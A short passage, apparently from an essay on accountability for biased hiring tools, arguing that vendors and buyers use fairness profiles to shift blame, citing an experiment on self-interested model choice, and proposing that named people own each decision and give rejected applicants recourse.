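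Vendors and buyers can also use a profile as an excuse. A vendor may publish the failure for older women, sell the tool anyway and argue that the buyer knew. The buyer may answer that the vendor offered the tool for hiring. If each reader chooses which reading to apply, the outcome also depends on who the reader is. When people in the investment experiment chose for themselves, 59.0% picked the fairer model if the other model disadvantaged their own gender, but only 21.7% did if the other model favoured their gender.

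The remedy is to assign each decision to a named person. The vendor should state which uses of the tool it does not recommend, and the buyer should sign the record of its choice. A rejected applicant should not have to choose a reading. She should receive the result for her group, the name of a person who can change the decision, and the deadline for that person's reply.
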